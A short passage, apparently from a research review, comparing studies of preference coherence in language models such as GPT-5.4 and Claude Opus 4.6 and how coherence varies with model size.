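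The newest models in these preference tests, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than several models that Andrews and Sarkar tested for coherent beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rises with size in models released by early 2025, but the GPT-5.4 family did not show this pattern on a harder test.
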